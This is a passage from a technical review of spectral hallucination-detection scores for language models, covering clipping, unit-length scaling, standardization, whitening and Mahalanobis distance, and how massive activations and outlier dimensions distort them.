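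Clipping affects how INSIDE's main results should be read, because they compare EigenScore with clipping to other scores without it. On CoQA with LLaMA-7B, EigenScore leads lexical similarity by 5.6 points in that comparison, but by 3.8 points when both use clipping. On NQ, the lead shrinks from 2.7 to 1.7 points.

The benefit also depends on how one sets the thresholds. Chen and colleagues tried two alternatives to the memory bank on LLaMA-7B.

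| Source of thresholds | CoQA | NQ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No clipping | 79.3 | 75.9 |
| Current input only | 78.1 | 74.8 |
| Computed in advance from a batch of inputs | 79.9 | 75.3 |
| Memory bank | 80.4 | 76.5 |

Thresholds from the current input made detection worse on both datasets. Precomputed thresholds improved it by 0.6 points on CoQA and worsened it by 0.6 points on NQ. Only thresholds from the memory bank improved detection on both. Chen and colleagues attribute the differences to how activations are distributed in each dataset. This is plausible, but some of the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

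The reported results include no repeated runs or error bars, but the dataset sizes give a rough idea of the uncertainty. If about half of the answers are correct, the standard error of a single AUROC is about 0.5 points on CoQA (7,983 questions) and 0.8 points on NQ (3,610 questions). The standard error of the difference between two independent results would be about 0.7 points on CoQA and 1.1 points on NQ. The actual uncertainty in the difference is probably smaller because both results use the same questions, although CoQA's questions are grouped by passage, which increases it.

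The CoQA gains of 1.1 and 1.2 points for EigenScore are therefore probably real, while the NQ gains of 0.6 and 0.8 could easily be chance. Clipping does better in all 12 comparisons in the first table, but these come from only four combinations of model and dataset. If clipping made no difference, all four would still come out positive about one time in 16. Chen and colleagues also compared their three sources of thresholds on the same datasets they used to report the gains, and picking the best of three this way tends to exaggerate an improvement.

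These results date from 2024, and both models are much weaker than current ones. A stronger model might react differently to clipping.

### Separate thresholds for each dimension

INSIDE's clipping would do little about outlier dimensions, even in the layer that EigenScore uses, because it sets each dimension's thresholds from that dimension's own past values. If a dimension has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 1, its thresholds are about 47.1 and 52.9, so a value of 50 passes through unchanged. The dimension from the previous section that switches between 10 and −10 gets thresholds of −10 and 10, so clipping has no effect on it.

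Clipping with these thresholds reduces a massive activation only if it is rare. If one dimension is very large in three of the 3,000 stored tokens, those values lie beyond the threshold and clipping reduces them to an ordinary size. But if it is very large in one token out of 20, perhaps because the model has massive activations at punctuation, the bank contains 150 such values and the threshold itself is very large.

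Clipping ordinary dimensions would barely change the spectrum. Clipping the top and bottom 0.2% of a bell curve removes about 0.7% of its variance. If every eigenvalue fell by 0.7%, EigenScore would fall by 0.003.

Clipping all dimensions to a single range, as in ReAct, reduces the influence of outlier dimensions much more. With limits of −2 and 2, values near 50 all become 2, which removes both the high level and the variation around it. The dimension that switches between 10 and −10 instead switches between 2 and −2, and adds 0.10 to EigenScore rather than 0.24. A shared range also discards any useful information in the exact values of outlier dimensions.

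The thresholds that INSIDE computed from the current input may have worked similarly. Chen and colleagues explain the risk of this approach by showing that the distribution of values within a token varies a lot between tokens. This suggests that they took percentiles over a token's 4,096 dimensions, which would clip the eight highest and eight lowest values, where outlier dimensions are most likely to be. With these thresholds, AUROC fell by more than a point on both datasets. But the clipping also changed the answers, so the result doesn't isolate how a shared range would affect the covariance matrix.

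### Clipping massive activations to a fixed range

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues clipped massive activations in Pythia-410M by limiting the values in the first token's hidden state to the range from −γ to γ. As they shrank the massive activation, matrix entropy rose and attention sinks generally weakened, though less predictably. Their figure caption instead describes "increased compression", which would mean lower entropy, but the main text is more likely to be right because it agrees with their theorem and their other experiments.

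Clipping can change some scores a lot. In the earlier example with 100 perpendicular tokens, clipping that reduces the first token's norm from 1,000 to 100 raises matrix entropy from 0.10 to 2.98 and the D-Score from 1 to 100. The mean log eigenvalue falls only from 4.70 to 4.65.

Clipping activations while the model is running can damage its output. Setting massive activations to zero made Llama-2-7B useless, and clipping to a very narrow range would have nearly the same effect. A detector can avoid this by running the model normally and clipping only the recorded hidden states, which would change the covariance spectrum but not the answers. INSIDE instead clips during generation in order to change the answers.

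The wide gap between massive and ordinary values makes it easy to choose a clipping range. In the Llama-2-7B example, limits of −20 and 20 would shrink all four massive activations and leave nearly all other values unchanged. The first token's norm would fall from over 90 times that of an ordinary token to about 1.3 times.

Recent spectral detectors don't seem to have adopted either kind of clipping. The EigenScore implementations in LM-Polygraph and the benchmark by Li and colleagues have no clipping step, and *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) doesn't mention one in its account of EigenScore. *Spectral Geometry for Deep Learning* (2026), which includes a chapter on EigenTrack, describes computing covariance matrices and their leading eigenvalues directly from hidden states. It is therefore fairer to compare later tests of EigenScore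 with INSIDE's unclipped results, such as 79.3 on CoQA, than with its main results.

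## Rescaling tokens and dimensions, or leaving them out

Clipping changes only the values beyond a threshold. A detector can instead rescale every token or every dimension, or leave some out of the matrix. All of these operations can act on recorded hidden states without changing the model's answers. Which one helps depends on whether a token with a large norm (a column of H) or an outlier dimension (a row of H) dominates the spectrum.

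### Scaling every vector to unit length

Dividing each hidden state by its length leaves only its direction. To see what this does to a log-determinant, write the entry of the Gram matrix for tokens i and j as ‖hᵢ‖ ‖hⱼ‖ cos θᵢⱼ. Then G = DCD, where D is a diagonal matrix of the lengths and C is the matrix of cosines. Since the determinant of a product is the product of the determinants,

log det G = Σ log ‖hᵢ‖² + log det C

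The first term depends only on the vectors' lengths. The second depends only on the angles between them, and is zero when all the vectors are perpendicular and negative otherwise.

A massive token's length affects only the first term. Scaling token vectors to unit length removes that term, and the massive token becomes one direction among m. In the earlier example of 100 perpendicular tokens, this raises the effective rank from 1.1 to 100. Scaling also stops two responses from getting different Hidden Scores merely because one has longer vectors.

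Scaling tokens doesn't remove the effect of an outlier dimension that they all share. In the earlier example, 100 perpendicular tokens of norm 10 share a component of norm 100. Suppose that component lies in a single dimension. Every pair of tokens then has a cosine of 10,000/10,100, or 0.99, and scaling can't change a cosine, so the effective rank stays at 1.1. Timkey and van Schijndel measured a similar average cosine, 0.98, in XLNet.

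Dividing each token by its length makes the log-determinant much more sensitive to a shared outlier dimension. If the common value rises from 100 to 110, the mean log eigenvalue of the unscaled matrix rises by only 0.002, because just one eigenvalue changes. After scaling, the same rise lowers the mean by 0.19. Most of each token's length comes from the common dimension, so dividing by the length shrinks the individual parts of all 100 tokens.

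Scaling tokens to unit length can also distort the score when a text has several massive tokens, as in models where punctuation is affected. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* measured cosine similarities approaching 1 between such tokens in Llama-2-7B. Suppose two tokens share a massive part of norm 1,000 and have separate ordinary parts of norm 10. In the unscaled matrix, the second token's squared distance from the first one's direction is about 200, similar to an ordinary token's contribution. After scaling, it is 0.0002, compared with 1 for an ordinary perpendicular token. In a text of 100 tokens, each additional massive token then lowers the mean log eigenvalue by about 0.085, so a response could score lower just because more of its periods are massive tokens.

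With sampled answers, scaling reduces the effect of a massive token but doesn't remove it. If nine answers have identical vectors and the tenth ends on a massive token in a perpendicular direction, the eigenvalues of C are 9 and 1. They would be the same if the tenth answer were completely different from the others.

Scaling vectors to unit length can also make EigenScore's constant α too large relative to the eigenvalues. Ten unit-length vectors have a total squared length of 10, so if the code divides the matrix by 4,095, the matrix's eigenvalues add up to only 0.0024. The floor of α = 0.001 would then hide most differences between answers. Leaving out that division avoids the problem.

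### Measuring length and direction separately

A detector can keep length as a separate feature instead of discarding it. Chain-of-Embeddings, a score that Yiming Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, combines the size of a hidden state's change from one layer to the next with its change in angle. They found larger steps and smaller angles in correct answers. Srey, Wu and colleagues found in *Learning Uncertainty from Sequential Internal Dispersion in Large Language Models* (2026) that this pattern varied between models and datasets. Length may therefore carry information about whether an answer is correct, but a rule that assumes the same direction for every model and dataset is unreliable.

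Their own detector, SIVR, measures how much each generated token's hidden state varies across layers. For a token with vectors h₁, …, hₙ at n layers, it computes

circular variance = 1 − ‖(1/n) Σ hₗ/‖hₗ‖‖

and the log-determinant of the covariance matrix of the same vectors, with a small constant added to the eigenvalues. Circular variance uses only directions, while the log-determinant also responds to length. A small trained transformer takes both features for every token, together with the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities and a compressed copy of the hidden states, and predicts whether the response is wrong.

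Srey and colleagues justify using both features with an exact identity. If μ is the average length of the vectors and r is the length of their mean vector divided by μ, then

total variance = variance of the lengths + μ²(1 − r²)

Four parallel vectors with lengths of 10, 20, 30 and 40 have a total variance of 125, all of it from length, and a circular variance of 0. Four perpendicular vectors of length 25 have a total variance of 469, all of it from direction, and a circular variance of 0.5.

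Srey and colleagues use this identity to derive an upper limit on the log-determinant. The limit is not very informative in practice because, as with EigenScore, only the added constant keeps the logarithm finite. The identity still shows that a single measure of total spread mixes two different things.

An outlier dimension affects the two features differently. If its value is the same at every layer, subtracting the mean over layers removes it from the covariance matrix. Circular variance is computed without subtracting the mean, so the outlier still affects it. It equals 1 − √((1 + (n − 1)S)/n), where S is the average cosine between pairs of layers, so with 33 layers and S = 0.99 it is only 0.005. The trained network can learn to use small differences near zero, which a fixed threshold chosen on another model could not do. The ablation by Srey and colleagues keeps or removes both features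 together, so we don't know how much the unit-length step contributes on its own.

### Standardizing each dimension

Standardization rescales the rows of H instead of its columns. For dimension k, it computes

zₖ = (xₖ − μₖ)/σₖ

where μₖ and σₖ are that dimension's mean and standard deviation in reference data. A dimension that always equals 50 drops out. The dimension from the EigenScore example that switched between 10 and −10 instead switches between 1 and −1, if its standard deviation is also 10 in the reference data. In ten otherwise identical answers, it then raises EigenScore by about 0.05 instead of 0.24.

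Computing the statistics from reference data, rather than from the tokens or answers being scored, avoids the forced zero eigenvalue and the division by zero described earlier, as long as every dimension varies in the reference data.

The effect of standardizing depends heavily on whether the reference data include first tokens. In Llama-2-7B, dimension 1415 averages about 2,557 at the first token. Suppose its standard deviation is 0.5 at other tokens and each reference text has 100 tokens. If the reference data include first tokens, the standard deviation rises to 254, and a massive activation becomes a z-score of about 10. This is harmless because it adds only about 100 to the token's squared length, which is typically about 4,096 after standardizing. If the reference data exclude first tokens but the detector scores them, the same activation becomes a z-score of 5,114. The first token's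 squared length is then about 6,400 times that of an ordinary token, so the first token dominates the spectrum as it did before standardizing.

A small drawback of including the first tokens is that standardization then shrinks the ordinary tokens' spread in dimension 1415 to 0.002, effectively deleting that dimension for them. Excluding the first tokens from both the reference data and the score preserves the ordinary tokens' variation.

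Standardization works on one dimension at a time, so it can't remove a dominant direction that is spread over many dimensions. If every pair of 4,096 standardized dimensions had a correlation of 0.1, one direction would still have 10% of the total variance, about 456 times as much as any other. Whitening addresses such correlations.

Rescaling every dimension to the same variance can also amplify noise. A dimension that barely varies gets the same weight as one that varies a lot, even if its small variation is unrelated to the content of the text.

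### The word-similarity test

Timkey and van Schijndel tested standardization by comparing models with human judgments of how similar or related two words are. They used 4,577 word pairs from four datasets (RG65, WS353, SimLex-999 and SimVerb-3500). Since the ratings are for words without context, the researchers averaged each word's hidden states over 200 to 500 Wikipedia sentences. They then measured how well the ranking of pairs by cosine similarity matched the human ranking at every layer of GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet.

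Standardization worked best of the methods they compared, improving agreement with people at every layer except BERT's early ones. Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation also helped in most cases, but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant dimensions have very large variances. Replacing each vector's values with their ranks improved agreement at all layers and needs no reference data, but the gains were often smaller.

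With the original vectors, agreement with people fell sharply towards the end of the network, and earlier researchers had taken this as a sign that late layers lose general word meaning. After standardization, the late layers agreed with people about as well as the middle layers or better. The late layers still contained the information, but a few dimensions had obscured it in the cosine similarity scores.

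Timkey and van Schijndel used the original similarities in their experiment on setting single dimensions to zero, and didn't test whether standardized similarities match the model's behaviour better. Removing the dominant dimensions hardly changed the predictions of GPT-2 and XLNet, which is a good reason to reduce the weight of those dimensions. But the experiment doesn't show that all dimensions deserve the equal weight that standardization gives them.

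These findings may not fully carry over to hallucination scores, because the test averaged over hundreds of contexts, which removes much of the variation that EigenScore and the Hidden Score use. The first position also had a strong effect. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, two tokens in the first position had an average cosine similarity above 0.99, compared with 0.62 for other tokens. Some of the benefit of standardization may therefore have come from reducing the effect of massive activations.

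### Standardization in a trained probe

*Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) trains a classifier on standardized hidden states to predict whether source passages support a response. A separate observer model reads the passages, the question and the finished response. The method averages the observer's middle-layer hidden states over the response tokens, standardizes each dimension with training-set statistics, keeps 512 principal components, and applies logistic regression.

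Standardization serves a different purpose here than it does for a spectral score, which is to make the penalty on large weights equally strict for all dimensions. Training penalizes large weights equally in every dimension, but a dimension with a large variance needs only a small weight to influence the prediction. Without standardization, it mostly escapes the penalty, whether or not it is useful.

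Rathmayr and colleagues point out that all the steps combine into one weighted sum of the original hidden state. Standardization therefore doesn't let the probe use anything that a linear classifier on the raw values couldn't, though it affects which weights training finds. A spectral score has no trained weights to compensate, so standardizing changes the score directly.

Averaging over only the response tokens also protects the probe, because it leaves out the first token of the text. Rathmayr and colleagues average this way because faithful and unfaithful responses to the same passage share the same prompt tokens. They didn't test the probe without standardization, so the popularity of standardization in recent work is not evidence of how much it helps.

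Reference statistics apply only to the model and conditions that produced them. When Rathmayr and colleagues accidentally used different numerical precision for fitting and testing, AUROC fell by between 0.02 and 0.16. That drop includes effects on both the trained weights and the standardization, but a spectral score could also degrade if its means and standard deviations are outdated.

### Using the model's own normalization layer

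Most current models apply RMSNorm, the normalization step described earlier, before each attention or feed-forward block. Without its learned weights, RMSNorm scales each hidden state to unit length and multiplies it by √d, a constant that doesn't affect the order of the scores. No entry can then exceed √d (64 when d is 4,096), even at a massive token.

Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* that normalization weights are much smaller than average in outlier dimensions, for example 0.006 compared with 1. They interpret the outliers as a means of rescaling. One very large value increases ‖h‖, so normalization shrinks all the other dimensions, and the small weight then nearly cancels the outlier itself.

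In the earlier example, each token has a value of 100 in a common dimension and an individual part of norm 10. Applying these weights reduces the common dimension's share of the squared length from 99% to 0.4%, and the cosine between tokens from 0.99 to 0.004. This would correct the distortion in effective rank, matrix entropy and the D-Score, and it needs no reference data because the model has already learned the weights.

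The outlier would still affect the log-determinant. After normalization, the individual part has a norm of 6.4, compared with 64 without the outlier. Raising the outlier from 100 to 110 shrinks that part further and lowers the mean log eigenvalue by 0.19, the same amount as with unit-length scaling. Scaling the normalized vectors to unit length again would remove this effect, since the outlier no longer makes up much of their length.

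The weights are meant for the next block's computation, so they can also make a detector less effective. At layer 7 of Qwen3-4B, for example, they make the first token's vector much longer than the others. BERT already applies normalization at the end of each layer. *BERT Busters* (2021) attributes BERT's outlier dimensions to large scaling factors and biases in the same dimensions throughout the network. Because BERT's normalization layers help to produce the outliers, applying normalization again probably wouldn't remove them.

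### Leaving out the first token

For a score over one response, the easiest remedy is to leave out the first token. This deletes one row and one column of the Gram matrix and requires no reference data or list of dimensions. The model must still read the token, because removing it from the input ruined Gemma 7B's predictions. Removing its column from the matrix of recorded hidden states does not affect the model.

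Leaving out the first token loses very little information. In a model that reads from left to right, the first token can attend only to itself, so its hidden state can't depend on anything that follows. If the text begins with a special start token, that hidden state is identical for every question and answer, apart from rounding. Even when the first token is an ordinary word, its identity hardly matters. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* tested each vocabulary item as the first token in seven Llama and Qwen models, and between 98.4% and 99.9% of the items developed massive activations.

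Attention to sink tokens can still be informative. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that several attention-based detectors in effect measure how strongly attention concentrates on sinks. That signal is in the attention weights of later tokens, and the first token's hidden state can't contain it, so a detector can use those weights and still leave the first token out of its covariance matrix.

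Leaving out only the first token isn't enough in some models. In Llama-2-7B, the first period or line break also has massive activations. Sun and colleagues found them at several kinds of token in Llama-2-70B, Mistral-7B, Falcon-40B and Phi-2, including punctuation and words such as "from". A more general rule would be to leave out any token whose norm is more than, say, ten times the median. The gap in norm is usually so wide that the exact multiple shouldn't matter much. Unlike the first token, these later tokens can reflect the preceding text, so leaving them out loses slightly more information.

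Some recent models may not need this remedy. Qiu and colleagues measured a largest activation of only 38.5 in Qwen3-Next, which has gated attention. They also saw no massive activations in GPT-OSS, although Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues had reported them at its first token. Both models still had outlier dimensions, which this remedy doesn't address.

### Deleting outlier dimensions

Deleting a row of H removes an outlier dimension completely, whether the problem is its level or its variation. But it also removes any information about each token contained in that variation, and it requires a list of dimensions to delete.

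Researchers define outlier dimensions in different ways. Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff, whose experiments appear below, count dimensions with at least five times the average variance. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, count those whose typical magnitude is in the top 1% of all values in the layer. The first rule can miss a dimension whose values are large but vary little, and the second can miss one whose values vary widely around zero. Outlier dimensions also differ between layers. Most of those that Macocco and colleagues found in the last layer were not outliers in earlier layers.

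The same dimension can be both an outlier dimension and the site of a massive activation. In Qwen3-235B, Qiu and colleagues found that dimension 1423 exceeds 1,000 at the first token and is also unusually large at most other tokens. Leaving out the first token would solve only part of the problem, and deleting the dimension would also discard its values at ordinary tokens.

### Do outlier dimensions carry useful information?

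The strongest evidence that outlier dimensions carry task information comes from models trained for a specific task. In *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023) trained eight small models on five yes-or-no language tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive, then tried to do each task with a single threshold on the dimension with the largest variance. In GPT-2, average accuracy fell only from 81.9% to 79.7%. In BERT it fell from 83.6% to 69.4%, and in RoBERTa from 88.2% to 71.2%.

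Even in BERT, the fifth-largest outlier dimension was almost sufficient for one of the tasks, so a rule that deletes all high-variance dimensions could remove most of the useful signal. But these models were trained to separate two classes, and that training may have put the signal in those dimensions. The results don't show that a general language model separates true from false answers in its high-variance dimensions.

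Other studies link outlier dimensions to word frequency. In *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022) found that the magnitude of outlier dimensions in BERT and RoBERTa correlates with how common the current token is. Macocco and colleagues found that last-layer outlier dimensions bias newer models towards predicting common words as the next token. They gave eight models 50,000 passages of 100 words each, set the outlier dimensions to zero, and measured how often the models predicted the next token correctly.

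| Model | Outlier dimensions | Accuracy, all dimensions | Accuracy, outlier dimensions set to zero |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 28 | 46.6% | 41.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 24 | 52.1% | 41.0% |
| Qwen-14B | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% |
| StableLM-12B | 23 | 49.4% | 30.2% |
| OPT-13B | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% |
| Gemma-9B | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% |

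Setting the same number of randomly chosen dimensions to zero changed accuracy by at most 0.1 points. With only its 36 outlier dimensions kept, Pythia-12B predicted "the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 passages. OPT and Gemma were exceptions and seem to make little use of their outlier dimensions in prediction.

Dimensions that carry information about word frequency could help a hallucination detector, because invented answers might contain rarer names than correct ones. But they could also mislead it by responding to harmless differences, such as whether an answer ends before or after its final period, which changes the likely next tokens.

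Qiu and colleagues offer evidence for the opposite view, that outlier dimensions act largely as constants. The same dimensions stayed large across inputs, and their small normalization weights suggest that they contribute little content. When the researchers trained two-billion-parameter models with a learned vector that amplifies chosen dimensions just before normalization, the largest activation fell from 2,800 to 640 and the final loss improved slightly. So the large values weren't essential once the model had another way to rescale.

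These findings are compatible because a dimension can have a large mean and still vary around it in useful ways. Qiu and colleagues mainly explain the large mean, whereas the studies of tasks and word frequency concern the variation. The balance between the two probably also differs across layers and models.

Experiments that disable dimensions inside a running model can't show how much a detector would lose by leaving those dimensions out. Puccetti and colleagues disabled two dimensions throughout BERT, and accuracy on a test of logical inference between sentences fell from 84.5% to 58.4%. Removing a constant value could cause such a drop if later layers rely on it, even though a constant can't help a detector distinguish true answers from false ones. They also note that BERT can recover fully when the dimensions are disabled before training on the task, so other dimensions can take over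 their role.

A direct test would compute the same spectral score on the same answers with all dimensions, without the outlier dimensions, and with only the outlier dimensions. Until someone runs this test on a given model, standardization is the safer choice, because it subtracts each dimension's mean and keeps its variation, rescaled to match the other dimensions.

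## Whitening and the removal of leading directions

Whitening is a linear map, fitted on reference data, that gives every direction the same variance and removes all correlations between dimensions. Unlike standardization, it can remove a dominant direction that is spread across many dimensions. A milder alternative removes the mean and a few leading directions and leaves the rest unchanged.

### How whitening works

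Given N reference hidden states x₁, …, x_N, whitening takes four steps:

1. Compute their mean μ and subtract it from each.
2. Compute the d × d covariance matrix C = (1/N) Σ (xᵢ − μ)(xᵢ − μ)ᵀ.
3. Decompose it as C = UΛUᵀ. The columns of U are perpendicular directions, called principal components, and the diagonal matrix Λ holds the variance along each one.
4. For any new hidden state x, compute z = Λ^(−1/2) Uᵀ(x − μ). This measures x along each component and divides by that component's standard deviation.

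Suppose two dimensions each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9. Standardization leaves them unchanged. The variance is 1.9 along the diagonal where both rise together and 0.1 along the diagonal where one rises as the other falls. Whitening shortens the vector (1, 1) from 1.41 to 1.03 and lengthens (1, −1) from 1.41 to 4.47, so an unusual deviation counts for more than a common one.

Su, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Whitening Sentence Representations for Better Semantics and Faster Retrieval*, applied whitening, an old statistical method, to sentence vectors from BERT. They argued that cosine similarity assumes perpendicular, equally scaled axes. On the STS-B benchmark, the rank correlation (times 100) between cosine similarities and human ratings of sentence pairs rose from 59.0 to 68.2 when they estimated the covariance from other sentences, and to 71.3 when they used the benchmark's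 own sentences. On SICK-R, it fell from 63.8 to 63.6 and 60.6, respectively. Keeping only the first 256 of the 768 components gave similar results on STS-B. More recently, *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026) whitens language-model vectors to choose training examples.

### PCA and ZCA whitening

The four steps above describe PCA whitening, named after principal component analysis. ZCA whitening (zero-phase component analysis) adds a rotation back to the original axes:

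z = UΛ^(−1/2)Uᵀ(x − μ)

*Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation* (Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer, 2015) shows that a matrix W whitens data with covariance C whenever WᵀW = C⁻¹, so any two whitening matrices differ only by a rotation. The paper also shows that ZCA whitening keeps the whitened vectors as close as possible to the originals, while PCA whitening concentrates as much of the original variation as possible in the first few coordinates.

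The choice makes no difference to most spectral scores. If the columns of H are hidden states with μ already subtracted, the Gram matrix after whitening is

(WH)ᵀ(WH) = HᵀC⁻¹H

for every such W. The Hidden Score, matrix entropy, effective rank and D-Score are therefore the same under PCA and ZCA whitening. EigenScore can differ slightly because its centring step depends on the axes.

The scale of the covariance affects EigenScore but not cosine similarity. *WhiteningBERT* (2021) defines the covariance matrix without dividing by N, the number of reference vectors, which makes every whitened vector shorter by a factor of √N. EigenScore is sensitive to this change because it has a fixed floor of α = 0.001. With 10,000 reference vectors and 4,096 dimensions, the eigenvalues for ten typical answers would add up to about 0.001 instead of about 10, so the floor would hide most differences between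 questions.

### Removing only the leading directions

Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, proposed the milder method for word vectors such as Word2Vec and GloVe. They noticed that the vectors share a large mean, between a sixth and a half as long as a typical vector, and that a few directions contain much of the remaining variation. They subtract the mean and then remove the first D principal components. Their rule of thumb is D = d/100, where d is the number of dimensions, which would be about 41 directions in a model with 4,096 dimensions.

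This improved agreement with human similarity ratings in 13 of 14 tests; the exception was GloVe on a small dataset. The first two components largely encoded word frequency, much as some outlier dimensions do in transformers. *Effect of Post-processing on Contextualized Word Representations* (2021) applies the same procedure to transformer vectors.

The printed formula needs a small correction before anyone uses it on hidden states. Both papers give it as

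v′ = (v − μ) − Σ (uᵢ · v) uᵢ

where the sum covers the D leading components uᵢ. Since the sum uses v instead of v − μ, every output vector keeps a constant −(uᵢ · μ) along each direction that the method was supposed to delete. If one of those directions is an outlier dimension with a mean of 50, every vector ends up with −50 there. Using v − μ inside the sum avoids this.

Removing the leading directions keeps the relative variances of the others, whereas whitening enlarges the smallest variances until they match the largest. Removal also discards whatever the leading directions contain. For example, if removal deletes the dimension that switches between 10 and −10 in the earlier examples, its value becomes 0. Whitening, like standardization, only shrinks it.

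### When whitening can change the ranking of responses

In one case, whitening can't affect AUROC at all. Let S be the d × d covariance matrix of the vectors in one response, and suppose it has full rank, meaning that no eigenvalue is zero. A fixed invertible matrix A turns S into ASAᵀ, and

log det(ASAᵀ) = log det S + 2 log |det A|

The last term is the same for every response, so the order of the scores doesn't change. This applies to whitening, standardization and any other fixed invertible map. Matrix entropy, effective rank and the D-Score can still change, because they depend on ratios between eigenvalues.

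A covariance matrix in d dimensions needs at least d + 1 vectors to have full rank. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, that means 4,097 tokens, and few responses are that long. But a detector could get a full-rank matrix by first reducing the hidden states to, say, 64 components and then computing the covariance over 300 tokens. Whitening those 64 components would not change the ranking of responses by log-determinant.

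With fewer vectors than dimensions, whitening can reorder the responses. Let Q be a d × T matrix whose columns are perpendicular, have length 1, and span the same space as the T token vectors in H. Then

log det(HᵀC⁻¹H) = log det(HᵀH) + log det(QᵀC⁻¹Q)

The first term is the log-determinant without whitening. The second depends on which directions the tokens occupy, and is larger when the reference data vary little in those directions. For example, if the reference variance is 100 along one axis and 1 along another, a single vector of length 10 along either axis has a log squared length of 4.6 before whitening. After whitening, the log squared length is 0 along the first axis and still 4.6 along the second. When T = d, the columns of Q span the whole space, and the second term is the same constant for every response.

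Adding a floor αI to the covariance also breaks the invariance, because adding it after a linear map gives a different result from adding it before. EigenScore adds such a floor and uses only ten vectors, so whitening can change its ranking.

### Whitening data with their own covariance

A detector cannot usefully whiten a response with the response's own covariance matrix, because this turns every full-rank covariance matrix into the identity matrix and every log-determinant into zero. If a response has T tokens and T is smaller than d, the centred tokens span at most T − 1 directions, and whitening gives all of these the same variance. Matrix entropy is then log(T − 1) and the D-Score is T − 1, so both depend only on the number of tokens.

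A small shared reference set causes a similar failure. Suppose the number of reference vectors N is no larger than d + 1, where d is the hidden dimension, the centred vectors span N − 1 directions, and a detector whitens within those directions. Each whitened reference vector then has squared length N − 1, and each pair has inner product −1. Any ten answers from the reference set therefore have the same Gram matrix, so a score computed from it is the same for every question and AUROC is 50%. The reference data should come from questions other than those being scored.

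### Too few reference vectors

INSIDE's memory bank holds 3,000 hidden states, which are too few to estimate a covariance matrix in 4,096 dimensions. After the mean is subtracted, they span at most 2,999 dimensions, so the estimated variance is zero in at least 1,097 directions. Whitening would have to divide by zero in those directions.

With more data, none of the estimated variances are zero, but they are still inaccurate. Suppose the true variance is 1 in every direction. The estimates from N independent vectors then range from about (1 − √(d/N))² to (1 + √(d/N))², according to the Marchenko–Pastur law. For d = 4,096 and 10,000 vectors, the range is 0.13 to 2.69, so whitening would correct for a 20-fold difference that doesn't exist. Narrowing the range to between 0.81 and 1.21 takes about 410,000 independent vectors. Tokens from the same text resemble each other, so in practice even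 more would be needed.

Shrinkage reduces this error by mixing the estimated matrix with a multiple of the identity matrix I:

C_shrunk = (1 − λ)C + λvI

where v is the average variance over all dimensions and λ lies between 0 and 1. Directions with an estimated variance of zero now get λv, so the division is possible. At λ = 1, whitening only subtracts the mean and rescales every direction equally. Ledoit and Wolf published a formula in 2004 that chooses λ from the data. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) uses it to allow for correlations between six features, which it estimates from 150 rows. In one test, the formula chose λ = 0.79, and the result barely changed, from −0.149 to −0.147. Heavy shrinkage is safe partly because it leaves so little of the whitening.

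An outlier dimension can make shrinkage much stronger than it looks. In the Llama-2-7B example, dimension 1415 has a standard deviation of 254 if the reference data include first tokens. If the other dimensions have a standard deviation of 0.5, the average variance v is about 16, or 64 times that of an ordinary dimension. With λ = 0.1, shrinkage adds 1.6 to every variance. An ordinary variance of 0.25 becomes about 1.8 and one of 0.025 becomes about 1.6, which nearly erases the tenfold difference between them.

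Standardizing each dimension before applying shrinkage prevents one dimension from setting the average variance for all the others. Kessy and colleagues describe forms of whitening that standardize each dimension and then remove the correlations. Without shrinkage, these produce the same Gram matrix as ordinary whitening, so the order matters only when shrinkage is applied.

### Mahalanobis distance

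Mahalanobis distance is the length of a vector after whitening:

MD(x)² = (x − μ)ᵀC⁻¹(x − μ) = ‖W(x − μ)‖²

In the two-dimensional example, the point (1, −1) is 4.47 from the mean after whitening, and (1, 1) is 1.03 from it. The squares of these distances are diagonal entries of the whitened Gram matrix.

The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) groups Mahalanobis distance with EigenScore as methods that examine internal states. EigenScore computes a new covariance matrix for each question and scores its spectrum, while Mahalanobis distance uses a fixed covariance matrix to score how unfamiliar a single vector is. Because rare but correct answers can also be unfamiliar, *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) includes a relative version that subtracts the vector's distance from a general-purpose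 corpus.

PALE, a detector that Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Bolster Hallucination Detection via Prompt-Guided Data Augmentation*, compares two such distances. A strong language model writes truthful and deliberately false answers to a set of questions. Another model processes them, and PALE fits a mean and a covariance matrix to the hidden states of each group. For a new answer z, it computes

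δ = MD(z, false answers) − MD(z, truthful answers)

A high δ means that z is closer to the truthful group. The paper calls δ a truthfulness score but then says that high values indicate hallucination, which contradicts the formula and reverses the ranking.

PALE handles the estimation problem by keeping only the five leading directions in each group, which are also the directions that outlier dimensions and massive activations are most likely to dominate. In the method section, PALE averages the hidden states of all tokens. If that includes the first token, the average depends heavily on the number of tokens. A massive activation of 2,557 contributes about 51 to an average over 50 tokens and about 26 over 100. According to the experimental section, however, PALE uses the last token, which would largely avoid this.

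PALE had the highest AUROC in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. In one of the exceptions, where a Llama 3.1 model answered questions about given passages, PALE reached 57.9%, while a score based on the overlap in wording between sampled answers reached 74.4%. Li and colleagues found that the distance-based score beat a directly trained classifier on all four datasets. They didn't compare that score with one based on ordinary distance to the two group means, so their results don't show how much the whitening contributes.

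### Whitening and types of hallucination in GPT-2

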